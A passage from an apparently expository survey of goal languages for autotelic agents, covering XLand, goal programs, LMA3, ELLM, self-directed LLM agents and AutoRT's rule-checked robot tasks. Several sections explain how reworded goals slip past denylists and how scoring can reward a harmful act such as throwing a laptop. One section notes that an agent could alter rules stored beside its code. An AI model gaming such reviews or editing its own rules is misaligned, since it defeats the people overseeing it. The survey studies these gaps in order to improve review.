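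The XLand researchers trained five successive generations of agents. Each generation after the first learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The researchers then tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks, which combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven kinds of co-player. None of the test games had appeared in training, even with different colours.

The agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. The others were impossible even for a person, mostly because they required making another player hold something or stand on a particular floor. On nine tasks out of ten, the agent scored at least 82% of a benchmark set by the best mixture of previously trained agents. This benchmark compares the agent with other XLand agents, so it doesn't measure how close the agent came to perfect play.

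Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent had trained on about 700,000 games, none of them capture the flag, but it could still fetch the opponent's cube and carry it home. It averaged 585 out of a possible 900 on the hand-written tasks. On a selection of these tasks, another 30 minutes of training more than tripled its reward on average.

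The choice of tasks mattered as much as the number available. In an experiment on later-stage training, performance fell by about 65% when the researchers removed the program that matched tasks to the agent's ability.

Bauer and colleagues then tested whether an agent could learn a new task as quickly as a person. Their agent, AdA, keeps a memory of its previous attempts at a task but does not update its neural network between them. They trained the single-player version for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Given several attempts at each of 1,000 test tasks, AdA improved on more than 80% of them.

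They also compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved over repeated attempts, and AdA improved at least as fast as the players on most tasks. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rates of improvement are more informative than the final scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object to move another. AdA solved some that people couldn't, probably because those tasks required precise control.

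Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better on unfamiliar tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger of the two models tested. Both pools used the same goal grammar, so the gain came from more worlds and more combinations of goals and production rules.

MAGELLAN has since moved the choice of goal from the training system into the agent, though in a much simpler text world.

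### Does a fixed goal language make an agent narrow?

XLand is strong evidence against the simplest version of Colas and colleagues' claim about bounded goal spaces, which is that a fixed goal language produces an agent with a narrow set of skills. XLand's goal language has four relations, yet agents trained there learned to explore, use tools, and play games they had never seen. AdA did so with only a few hundred goals.

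The failures also had more to do with the training worlds than with the goal language. Stooke and colleagues' agent fell into chasms and got stuck because its training worlds had no inescapable ones. AdA failed the task that required using one object to move another, a situation that Bauer and colleagues note is extremely rare in XLand. XLand's grammar can easily state the goals of both tasks.

However, the experiments don't test a harder version of the claim. All of the test tasks take place in XLand, and its grammar describes almost everything the agents had to do. The researchers didn't compare their agents with any that had free-text goals in the same world, so we don't know how much such goals would add. XLand's grammar also can't express some useful goals, such as stacking three cubes in a certain order or throwing a ball into a box as many times as possible, because these need a language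 that can express time and scoring.

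## Goals written as programs in a restricted language

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues built a goal language that can express timing and scoring, which XLand's grammar leaves out. Each goal is a program that reads the record of an episode and returns a score. The language is still a goal grammar because its vocabulary and rules are fixed, but it allows infinitely many goals because programs can be any length.

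The researchers, mostly cognitive scientists, wanted to understand how people invent goals and did not train an agent to pursue the programs. Their results therefore show what kinds of goals such a language can produce, but not what an agent would gain from pursuing them.

### Ninety-eight games from a simulated bedroom

The researchers built a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin, furniture and household objects such as a laptop. They recruited people online to explore the room and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants could play their game and revise it, and the task took about 44 minutes on average. The researchers then discarded duplicates, unclear games and games that broke the rules, which left 98.

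Most of the games involved throwing something. *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation* (Davidson, Gureckis and Lake, 2022), an earlier paper on the same games, also describes building towers, sorting objects, and dropping blocks one by one to make a path from the rug to the desk.

The researchers then translated every game into code by hand. They started with the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which computer scientists use to describe planning problems, but it had no terms for many things participants wanted. So they alternated between translating games and extending the language.

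### One game in words and in code

One participant's game was "Throw a dodgeball into the bin to score points". The player earned a point for each ball in the bin and lost a point for every five throws. The program below closely follows the researchers' translation, but adds a setup and an ending, which the participant did not ask for, to show all four parts of the language.

```
(:setup
  (exists (?h - hexagonal_bin)
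    (game-conserved (on bed ?h))))

(:constraints (and
  (preference throwInBin
    (exists (?d - dodgeball ?h - hexagonal_bin)
      (then
        (once (agent_holds ?d))
        (hold (and (not (agent_holds ?d)) (in_motion ?d)))
        (once (and (not (in_motion ?d)) (in ?h ?d))))))
  (preference throwAttempt
    (exists (?d - dodgeball)
      (then
        (once (agent_holds ?d))
        (hold (and (not (agent_holds ?d)) (in_motion ?d)))
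        (once (not (in_motion ?d))))))))

(:terminal (>= (count throwAttempt) 10))

(:scoring (+ (count throwInBin)
             (- (/ (count throwAttempt) 5))))
```

The setup requires the bin to be on the bed, and `game-conserved` means it must stay there during play. The preferences, in the section labeled `constraints`, describe the events that count. For `throwInBin`, the agent must hold the ball, then the ball must move without the agent holding it, and then it must lie still in the bin. A snapshot of the ball in the bin would not show whether the agent threw it or put it there.

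The `terminal` section stops the game after ten throws. The scoring section adds up the points, so a player who gets six of the ten balls into the bin scores 6 − 10/5 = 4. The program subtracts a fifth of a point for every throw, whereas the participant's rule, read literally, subtracts nothing until the fifth throw.

A separate program, the interpreter, runs each goal program on a recording of play and computes the score. The researchers used it to check their translations against 382 recordings of the participants. Of the 249 components in the 98 programs, 226 were satisfied in at least one recording. The researchers judged 11 of the other 23 to be difficult but possible, and the remaining 12 relied on conditions that the interpreter did not support. Only 56 of the 98 participants satisfied every component of their own program. Some of the other 42 translations may have been wrong, but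 people can also fail at their own games.

### How the generator writes new games

The researchers also built a goal generator, which has a scoring function and a search procedure. The scoring function estimates how closely a program resembles one that a person would create:

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

Here φ(g) is a list of 89 numbers that describe the program *g*, though the paper's supplement gives 50 features for the final version, and θ is a list of learned weights. Some features measure how similar the code is to the human programs. Others record whether the program uses every variable it defines, or what share of its conditions people satisfied at least once in the recordings.

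To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 corrupted copies of each human program, 100,352 in all. For each copy, they deleted a random piece of the program and let the grammar grow a random replacement. The result usually obeys the grammar but makes little sense. Training then adjusts the weights to minimize

L = −log [ exp f(g⁺) / ( exp f(g⁺) + Σ exp f(g⁻) ) ]

where g⁺ is a human program and the sum covers corrupted ones. This number, the loss, is small when the human program scores much higher than the corrupted ones.

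The researchers used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into cells and keeps the best one in each, because a search that kept only the highest scorers would produce many versions of the same game. Each program goes into one of 2,000 cells based on how many preferences it has, which of nine typical preferences they resemble, and whether it has a setup.

1. The algorithm fills some of the cells with random programs from the grammar.
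2. It picks a stored program and changes it, for example by regrowing one part or swapping parts with another program.
3. It scores the new program and finds its cell.
4. It keeps the new program if the cell is empty or the current occupant has a lower score.

The search tested about 6.1 million candidates. When the researchers drew the same number of programs directly from the grammar, they filled only 251 cells, and only 11 of the programs passed a basic check for coherence. So a reviewer can learn from the grammar what the generator could propose, but very little about what it will propose.

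In 76% of the generated games, participants' recorded play had satisfied every component at least once. Without the features based on recorded play, the share fell to 29%.

### Human and generated games compared

Of the 2,000 programs the generator produced, 1,889 (94%) scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game, and exactly half scored higher than the median human game. This is weak evidence of quality because the search was maximizing the same score. People's opinions of the games are a better test.

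The researchers asked 100 people to rate games on seven five-point scales and collected 892 sets of ratings. The games were 30 human games, 30 "matched" generated games from the same cells as the human ones, and 30 "unmatched" generated games from cells that contained no human game.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Fun to play | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
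| Fun to watch | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Helpful for learning the environment | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Difficult (3 is about right) | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Creative | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Human-like | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The matched games did not differ significantly from the human games on any scale. The unmatched games did significantly worse on how understandable they were, how fun they were to play, how fun they were to watch, and how human-like they seemed. The same recordings accounted for more than half of the relevant play in only 7 of the 30 matched pairs, so the matched games were not simply copies.

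Several features of the study make these results less certain. The raters often disagreed, which makes real differences harder to detect. They read descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the programs, not the participants' own words, and this may have made the human games seem less human. The researchers also excluded the ten lowest-scoring unmatched games, so the true gap for unmatched games is probably larger.

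The human games occupied only 47 of the 2,000 cells, so nearly all of the generator's variety lies in the other cells, where ratings were lower. The scoring function also favours familiar games. It scored simple ball-throwing games highest, and raters found higher-scoring games less creative. A generator that imitates people this closely loses some of the novelty that a looser goal language is supposed to provide.

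### Searching for a forbidden structure

Nobody can read every program in this language, because conditions can contain other conditions without limit. But a person can read all of its building blocks in a few minutes, since there are only 26 predicates, a handful of operators for time and eight ways of counting events. Python, in which the Absolute Zero system writes its own programming tasks, is far too broad to read this way.

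Every program also has an explicit structure, so a reviewer can search the proposed goals automatically. Suppose that the reviewer does not want an agent to throw the laptop. The query could be:

```
for each preference in the program:
    for each variable ?x that could be a laptop:
        if any step requires (not (agent_holds ?x))
                         and (in_motion ?x):
            refuse the program
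```

The words "could be" matter because the language has a general type, `game_object`, that covers everything a player can throw. A search for only the word "laptop" would miss a game about throwing any object, just as deleting the animal words from IMAGINE's vocabulary still left "grasp any red thing" as a possible goal.

At a minute per program, a person would need about 33 hours to read the generator's 2,000 programs, while a computer could run the query on all of them in seconds. The reviewer could also add the query to the generator's 21 coherence tests. The generator keeps programs that fail these tests for use in its search but never outputs them, so the reviewer could block a goal without disrupting the search.

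The query would reject some harmless programs, such as one that takes away points for throwing the laptop. To avoid this, it would have to check whether the scoring section rewards or penalizes the event. Similarly, deleting the predicate `broken` would prevent goals about smashing lamps, but also a participant's game of throwing a block onto the desk without breaking anything there. A better rule would allow `broken` only in programs that penalize breakage or rule it out.

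The query would also miss some harmful programs, such as this one:

```
(:constraints
  (preference laptopOnBed
    (exists (?l - laptop)
      (at-end (on bed ?l)))))

(:scoring (- (* 100 (count laptopOnBed)) (total-time)))
```

This goal is to have the laptop on the bed at the end of the game, and the score falls as time passes. If the laptop starts on the far side of the room, throwing it is probably the fastest way to get it onto the bed, though the goal does not mention throwing.

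One remedy is to add a preference for throwing the laptop to every program and subtract a large number of points each time it occurs, so that the agent is penalized for the throw whatever its goal. But Davidson and colleagues designed their interpreter to miss an event when in doubt rather than count one that did not happen. That is sensible for awarding points, but it could let a banned throw go unpenalized, so the reviewer would need a stricter interpreter.

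### Different wording, same meaning

The query fails on `laptopOnBed` because it examines how a goal is written, not what the goal leads an agent to do. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes this difference using a distinction from linguistics. A goal's syntax is its form, while its semantics, or meaning, is the preference it expresses among policies (ways of behaving).

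Two goals can have nearly the same meaning in different words. Abel and Ho give the example of "eating out less" and "cooking at home more", though the second is easier to plan for. Code can also express the same condition in different ways. For example, `(not (or (agent_holds ?x) (not (in_motion ?x))))` is logically identical to the condition in the laptop query. A program can convert both to a standard form before searching, but this will not reveal a throw in `laptopOnBed`.

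A reviewer can better understand a goal program by running it on examples. Davidson and colleagues did something similar when they used recordings to check whether the matched games were copies. A reviewer could make two recordings, one of the agent carrying the laptop to the bed and one of it throwing the laptop there, and compare their scores. Under `laptopOnBed`, the throw scores higher because it is faster, so the reviewer would know to reject the goal. This test can only catch harms that someone thought to record.

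A small change in the scoring can also reverse what a goal encourages. Abel and Ho describe a runner who rewards herself whenever she improves on the previous day's time. Unless she also penalizes getting slower, her best strategy is to alternate between slowing down and speeding up. One of the generated games rewarded throwing balls but penalized getting them into the bin. A reviewer therefore has to approve the preferences and the scoring together.

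### What a goal language cannot express

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Abel and Ho describe a theorem showing that, for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher total reward than every unacceptable one.

Suppose a robot fills two shelves in turn, each with either books or toys, and cannot see the first shelf from the second. Its owner will accept any policy that puts the same kind of thing on both. The rewards are *a* for books and *b* for toys on the first shelf, and *c* for books and *d* for toys on the second.

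- Books on both shelves must beat books then toys, so a + c > a + d, which means c > d.
- Toys on both shelves must beat toys then books, so b + d > b + c, which means d > c.

These cannot both be true, so no Markov reward expresses what the owner wants. In their informal version of the theorem, Abel and Ho claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. That is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions a Markov reward can express any such set. They also cite a later result that a Markov reward can represent a preference among policies exactly when the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about time.

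A goal program can express the owner's preference, because it can check at the end whether the objects on the two shelves are of the same type. Abel and Ho compare the expressivity of several goal languages, including these:

| Goal language | What it can express, compared with a Markov reward |
|---|---|
| First-order logic, as in PDDL | The same |
| Constrained reward, which puts limits on other quantities | More |
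| Temporal logic | More, including the order of events |
| Reward-producing programs | More, including goals about time |

This comparison suggests that a simpler goal language is not always safer. If the language cannot express the owner's preference, every goal the reviewer can approve will rule out some acceptable behaviour or reward some unacceptable behaviour. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) also argue that reward functions cannot adequately represent every goal, whether people give the goals to machines or autotelic agents set their own.

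Davidson and colleagues say it is not obvious how to turn an abstract goal such as "I want to do well in school" into a program that produces rewards.

### Adding a predicate only after review

The researchers extended their language whenever it could not express part of a game. Some additions were widely useful, such as `agent_holds`, which appears 327 times in the human games, while others covered rare cases, such as `broken`, which appears twice. They wanted to describe the games accurately, not to control what an agent might do, but a reviewer could turn the same step into a checkpoint by letting the goal generator request a new predicate but not use it until a person approved it.

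For example, suppose the generator proposes a game about mopping the floor and requests a predicate called `wet`.

1. The request states what `wet` means, which objects it can apply to, and the code that decides whether an object is wet.
2. The reviewer runs this code on recordings, including some with wet objects, and checks that it gives the right answers.
3. The reviewer looks at `wet` in combination with each type of object and each existing predicate, and notices that an agent could aim to make the laptop wet.
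4. The reviewer allows `wet` only for the floor and the rug.

The fourth step would require changing the language, which currently puts few restrictions on what a predicate can apply to. Its grammar even allows a goal that requires the bin to be inside a ball.

Adding `wet` to the language doesn't affect earlier approvals, because no existing program uses it, but other changes do. If the designers add a kitchen knife to the room, every approved goal about `game_object` will also cover knives. Changing the distance that counts as `near` changes the meaning of every goal that uses the word. A computer can list the affected programs, and the reviewer should look at those again.

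This process would slow the generator whenever it needed a new predicate, but that might not happen often. The human games contained 126 distinct structures, such as "the agent holds an object", and half of them appeared only once. People built all of them from the same 26 predicates and a few numerical functions such as distance.

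## LMA3: goals proposed in free text

In LMA3, a language model writes the agent's goals in ordinary English, describes what the agent achieved, and decides whether it succeeded. A reviewer has no list of predicates to approve. Colas and colleagues presented the system in August 2023 and called it the first autotelic agent in a text world to start with no goals of any kind. They used a version of ChatGPT from March 2023, so a current model would probably make fewer of the mistakes described below.

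### One episode in the kitchen

The agent acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It reads a description of the kitchen and picks a command, such as slicing a potato or opening the fridge. The game has 143 commands, of which 30 to 50 are available at any step. An episode lasts 25 steps, and the kitchen always starts in the same state.

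For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practises only goals it has already achieved. After that, the language model proposes new ones, such as "rearrange the yellow apple and yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard".

1. As goal generator, the model receives a record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has reached before. It writes a new goal and picks two to four of the old ones as steps. Here it chose "pick up the yellow apple" and "take the yellow potato", followed by "place the yellow potato in the kitchen cabinet" and then "place the yellow apple in the cupboard".
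2. The agent's memory holds the shortest sequence of commands that has achieved each known goal. The agent runs the four sequences one after another, though one time in five it cuts the last one short. It spends any remaining steps on random commands, favouring those it has rarely used.
3. As relabeler, the model reads the record of the episode and lists up to ten things that the agent achieved. It can ignore the cupboard and mention something the agent did by accident, such as opening the dishwasher.
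4. As goal-achievement function, the model decides whether the agent achieved the main goal, each of the four steps and each item on the relabeler's list. That can mean 15 verdicts for one episode.
5. The agent stores the commands behind each confirmed item, under the relabeler's wording.

The agent stores its skills as a readable list of English sentences paired with commands, and has no neural network of its own to train. These skills would not work in a rearranged kitchen. Colas and colleagues accepted this limit to save money, since they wanted to study goals rather than learning. Even so, a run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240 in calls to the language model.

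### Comparison with 69 hand-written goals

The researchers compared LMA3 with an agent that could pursue only 69 goals they had written by hand, such as cutting the parsley, frying the red potato or opening the fridge. A conventional program detected exactly which of these goals the agent had reached.

LMA3 never saw the list of 69 goals, but it learned to achieve most of them. The researchers then ran the same detection program over LMA3's stored command sequences to find any that achieved one of these goals under another description. After this relabelling, and with no further practice, LMA3 succeeded on 98% of the goals, compared with 100% for the restricted agent.

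The free-text agent missed very little that people had thought to ask for, but a version with no goal generator, which only repeated goals it had already achieved, also scored 98%. The result is therefore not evidence that the model's proposals helped. In such a small kitchen, practice and random commands seem to be enough.

The gap in the number of goals was much larger. LMA3 produced about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes. The restricted agent could never exceed 69, so this comparison was bound to favor LMA3.

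The model's judgments of success were also unreliable. People checked them on 100 episodes, 56 of them successes and 44 failures. The model rejected 9% of the successes (about five) and accepted 9% of the failures (about four). With so few failures in the sample, the true rate of false acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

A 9% error rate matters more when the agent usually fails. Suppose it attempts 1,000 goals and achieves 100 of them. The model would accept 91 of the real successes and 81 of the 900 failures, so nearly half of the recorded successes would be false. LMA3's memory could make this worse because it keeps only the shortest sequence for each goal, so a false success that took three commands would replace a real one that took ten.

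### How many of the 9,000 goals are new?

In the cupboard example, the model used three names for one cupboard and two verbs for picking something up. The count of 9,000 treats every wording as a separate goal. With three verbs (put, place, store) and three names for the cupboard, there are nine ways to describe putting the potato in it. If the average outcome had nine descriptions, LMA3 would have found 1,000 distinct outcomes. The researchers did not report how many descriptions share a meaning, so we don't know how many distinct outcomes it found.

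Joining simple goals also inflates the count. A fixed grammar that joined up to three of the 69 hand-written goals with "and" could express 69 + 2,346 + 52,394 = 54,809 goals, six times as many as LMA3 produced.

LMA3's longer descriptions came partly from its designers, who gave the relabeler a few sample descriptions that joined several actions or used broad words such as "ingredient". These samples caused a lasting increase in the diversity of goals, while adding the goal generator caused only a slight increase. A reviewer who wants to influence this agent should start with the samples, as with the descriptions given to IMAGINE.

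The researchers also measured diversity by grouping goals according to the stem of their first word, so that "cut the apple" and "cutting the parsley" count as the same type. If p_s is the share of goals with stem *s*, the measure is

D^q = (Σ p_s^q)^(1/(1−q))

With q = 0, this measure is the number of stems. As q approaches 1, rare stems count for less. But in both cases, the four goals "grab the apple", "take the apple", "get the apple" and "collect the apple" score 4, as high as four unrelated actions would. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that synonyms count as different, and give "grab" and "pick up" as an example.

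A third measure is more convincing because rewordings should score low on it. For each goal that only one run discovered, the researchers used a language model to estimate how much its meaning differed from that of the most similar other goal. On average, this difference was larger for LMA3's unique goals than for those of its simpler versions, so some of the novelty is probably real.

A slightly larger grammar would have covered some of these goals. "Refrigerate the yellow apple" isn't among the 69, but a rule for putting any of the seven ingredients in or on any of the seven pieces of furniture would cover it and add at most 49 goals. It is harder to see which rule would produce "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish".

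The goal generator's own proposals were less varied. Colas and colleagues report that its complex goals were all recipes of some kind, which they attribute to the narrowness of the kitchen setting. The cupboard goal is an exception, but the other two examples they print are meals.

The LMA3 paper argues that IMAGINE would do no better than the 69-goal agent, but it does not test this by running IMAGINE in CookingWorld. It assumes that IMAGINE's simulated partner would describe only the 69 goals, so swapping words in those descriptions would produce either nonsense, such as "open the parsley", or another goal on the list. The argument seems right under that assumption, but a partner who also mentioned putting things in the fridge would have given IMAGINE more descriptions to recombine.

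A longer list of goals can even slow an agent down. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained agents in another text world, where the hardest goals involved freezing and boiling water. When the simulated partner described too many details of what the agent had done, trivial goals filled the agent's memory and kept it from making harder discoveries. A relabeler that reports fewer details might therefore be better for both the agent and the reviewer.

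### Reading the goals and banning phrases

One run produced 9,000 descriptions, which would take a person 25 hours to read at ten seconds each. At any wage above $9.60 an hour, the reading would cost more than the run. Colas and colleagues estimate that training a neural network that copes with new situations would take about a million episodes. If new descriptions kept arriving at the same rate, reading them would take 2,500 hours.

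One goal in LMA3's list was "waste food", which is not among the 69 hand-written goals. The relabeler gave this description to something the agent had already done, so a reviewer could only stop the agent from storing the description and practising it again.

The reviewer might try to do this with a denylist of phrases. The narrow list in the table below bans "waste food". The broad list bans "waste", "throw away" and "trash". The goals "waste food" and "open the trash can" come from the LMA3 paper, and the others are invented.

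| Goal | Wastes food? | Narrow list | Broad list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste food | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Put the green apple in the trash can | Yes | Allows | Refuses |
| Throw the green apple away | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| Clear the counter: pick up the green apple, open the bin, put the apple inside | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| Open the trash can | No | Allows | Refuses |
| Use up the parsley so as not to waste food | No | Refuses | Refuses |

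The narrow list blocks one of the four wasteful goals and one harmless goal. The broad list blocks two of each. The broad list misses "throw the green apple away" because other words separate "throw" from "away". The reviewer could add that pattern, but the model can always word the goal differently.

More phrases would not help much with the goal of clearing the counter, because each step is harmless by itself and an agent that cooks needs most of them. "Put the apple inside" is fine if the previous step opened the fridge. LMA3 builds new goals by chaining steps that the agent has already mastered, so a reviewer should expect many goals like this.

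CookingWorld gives the reviewer a better option because, although the goals are free text, the agent can act only through 143 fixed commands, which a person could read in 24 minutes. A program could search each episode's record for commands that put an ingredient in the trash can. It would catch all four wasteful goals in the table, however the model worded them, if the agent used such a command to carry them out. It would miss food that the agent cooked and never ate, so the reviewer would still have to decide what counts as waste.

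A second language model could also judge what each goal means instead of searching for phrases, as in AutoRT, a system that proposes tasks for robots.

### ELLM: free proposals and limited rewards

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes ELLM, a method that also lets a language model propose goals but rewards only some of them. One of its test environments was Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft.

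The model reads a description of what the agent can see and carry, and suggests goals such as "chop tree". A separate program, the captioner, describes what the agent has just done. ELLM converts the caption *c* and the goal *g* into lists of numbers, E(c) and E(g), that represent their meanings. The reward is

R = cos(E(c), E(g)) if this exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise

where the cosine is close to 1 for sentences with similar meanings. If the model has suggested several goals, the agent receives the highest of their scores.

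The model can suggest building a house, but Crafter doesn't let the agent build one. The captioner never produces a sentence similar to that goal, so the agent gets no reward for it. Du and colleagues compared the goals the model suggested with those that earned a reward.

| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation, such as mining stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
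| Against common sense, such as attacking a plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in Crafter | 5.0% | 0% |

The captioner blocked every impossible goal, but the share of goals that defied common sense doubled. With a different prompt, 24.5% of the suggestions were impossible and none of them earned a reward, while goals that defied common sense made up 54.8% of the rewards. The captioner limits the agent to what the captioner can describe, which may include many goals that a reviewer would reject.

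That limit is easy to inspect. The captions in Crafter are fixed phrases attached to the agent's 260 possible actions, so a person could read them all in about 43 minutes. A reviewer who didn't want the agent to attack cows could delete the caption for that action. No wording of that goal would then earn a reward, as long as the remaining captions were different enough in meaning.

Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on 1,747 descriptions, about half of them written by people, which made the limit less precise. An agent that chopped a tree would probably also earn the reward for chopping grass, because the two captions are similar. It never earned that reward when it did chop grass, because people had described the sapling it collected rather than the chopping.

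The captioner also limits what the agent can learn. One test asked agents to plant two plants in a row, but the captioner could not describe a row, so no agent could have practised this before the test. Colas and colleagues criticise ELLM because its captioner restricts the agent to a list of describable behaviours, though a reviewer would like this restriction.

ELLM still did well within its limits. Its agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents that only sought novelty and about nine for agents with perfect rewards. Gaps in the model's suggestions also held the agents back. For example, the model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone.

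For more open-ended uses, Du and colleagues suggest filtering the model's proposals, adding guidelines to its prompt, or having it choose from a fixed set of goals. They took the last approach in a simulated house, where the model answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place. The model could still pick unwise goals, but only from that set.

### Free-text goals in 2025 and 2026

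Later agents have fewer built-in limits. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, tools to run code and to read and write files. If the user doesn't set a task, the agent writes its own, solves it, and saves notes for the next run.

Left alone over several runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, and programs that check for leap years, palindromes and prime numbers. It also wrote several that check for square numbers and perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these exercises are common in language models' training data. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) similarly found that agents without a task settled into one of three patterns: building projects, investigating themselves, or philosophising. Training data probably explains much of this too.

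Some of the repetition occurred because the agent failed to record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without the task, and then set itself the same task again. It chose more varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record the task, its actions and the outcome together.

When users asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice, but it did not save the feedback and soon lost it. A reviewer who told this agent to avoid certain goals would have to repeat the instruction or store it somewhere permanent. The agent also ran in the folder that held its own code and could write files there, so it might alter or delete a rule stored in that folder. The researchers don't report that it changed any of its own code, and they don't count how often tasks repeated.

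Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested a much stronger model. They put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island with cubes, a rock and a ring, and left each for 30 hours with no task. The agents built towers, bowled with the rock, and tested the physics of throwing. The island reset every hour, and each agent started afresh with only its own notes.

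One agent drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It checked its notes each time and chose a shape it had not drawn before, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. LMA3's method would count these as 25 goals, while a reviewer might see one, so its count can exaggerate novelty. The count by Cloos and colleagues can understate novelty because they sorted activities into a fixed set of types, which they acknowledge limits how much variety they can detect.

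The agents' self-chosen activities also taught them useful skills. The researchers gave the experienced agents, and 13 agents that had never seen the island, an hour each to build as many five-block towers as possible. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the newcomers. Experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, against 3.5 for newcomers. The experienced agents did no better at building a single tall tower, and some did worse because they had written down false beliefs about how to stack blocks.

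Since these skills exist only as notes, a reviewer can remove one by editing text. One such skill is throwing the rock hard enough to create extra blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this from one agent's notes, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, and its scores on three other tasks did not change. But nearly all of the agents had found the trick without help, so an agent that lost it could probably find it again.

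People influenced the agents' goals only through a prompt and a short file that described the agent as curious and easily bored, and nobody intervened during the runs. Cloos and colleagues warn that an agent's tendency to direct itself could weaken human oversight, and they recommend extra monitoring and safe places to play. In one run, an agent threw the ring into the sea, and the next hourly reset brought it back.

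## AutoRT: free-text robot tasks checked against written rules

LMA3 set free-text goals in a simulated kitchen, but *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) let a language model write tasks for real robots that shared offices, kitchens and cafeterias with people. Google DeepMind built the system to collect training data. It gives the model a written list of rules, then checks each proposed task against the same rules. The researchers counted the filter's mistakes and compared free text with a fixed template, so their results bear on both reviewability and open-endedness.

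### From a camera image to a task

Each robot has one arm, a mobile base and a camera. A typical episode runs as follows.

1. The robot drives to a spot near some objects, within a boundary that the operators have set.
2. A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, describes the scene and names five objects in it, such as soap, a napkin and a sponge.
3. AutoRT chooses a controller for the arm. This can be a person working by remote control, a scripted routine that can only pick things up, or RT-2, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements.
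4. A language model reads the scene description and the rules, and proposes between three and ten tasks that suit the controller.
5. A second prompt, the filter, gives a language model the rules again. For each task, the model either names a suitable controller or rejects the task and gives a reason.
6. AutoRT picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it.
7. AutoRT scores how much the recorded images differ from earlier ones, and the robot starts again.

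AutoRT covers only part of the autotelic loop, because nothing in it learns while it runs. Its recordings are used later to train other robot models.

Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 distinct instructions, with just over 20 running at the busiest times. One person supervised three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones.

| Controller | Tasks that the prompt asks for | Episodes | Success rate |
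|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted routine | "Pick" and an object | 73,293 | 21% |
| Human operator | Complex, creative tasks for one arm | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | Seven sentence forms, such as "move x near y" | 936 | 4.7% |

In 95% of the episodes, then, the task was "pick" followed by whatever object the vision model had named. This is a goal grammar with one verb and an open list of nouns. The language model had real freedom to choose the task in only 4% of the episodes, and in those a person controlled the arm.

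### Nine rules and fourteen examples

Ahn and colleagues call their list of rules a robot constitution. It has four parts:

- Three general rules, adapted from the science fiction of Isaac Asimov. The robot may not injure a human being, must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first rule, and must obey people unless that conflicts with either.
- Three safety rules, which forbid tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical objects.
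- Two rules about the robot's body, which forbid lifting anything heavier than a book and any task that needs two arms.
- One rule that lets a user add a request, such as "collect gardening tasks".

Asimov's first law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Ahn and colleagues dropped that part because their robots could do little to prevent harm. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, since they thought people were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people.

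A reviewer can read these rules in about a minute. The word "sharp" covers scissors, cleavers and broken glass without anyone listing them, so a reworded task is less likely to get past such a rule than past a list of banned phrases. But a rule in a prompt only makes a forbidden task less likely, whereas deleting "flower" from IMAGINE's vocabulary makes flower goals impossible to state.

The filter's policy also includes the 14 sample tasks with answers in its prompt. The approved samples include watering a plant and putting beans into a coffee grinder. The rules forbid both if read literally, since a plant is a living thing and most coffee grinders are electrical. These samples probably teach the model to read the rules loosely. A reviewer who approved the nine rules without seeing the samples would expect the filter to reject more tasks.

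### Free text against a verb and an object

Before testing the filter, Ahn and colleagues compared three ways of proposing tasks. The template method joined a random verb from a fixed list to an object the vision model had detected. The unguided version of AutoRT wrote free-text tasks without a user's request, and the guided version received a request such as "how would you clean this mess?" They rated 75 tasks from each method across five scenes.

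| Method | Feasible | Relevant to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 39 (52%) | 20 (27%) |
| Free text, unguided | 62 (83%) | 21 (28%) |
| Free text, guided | 58 (77%) | 46 (61%) |

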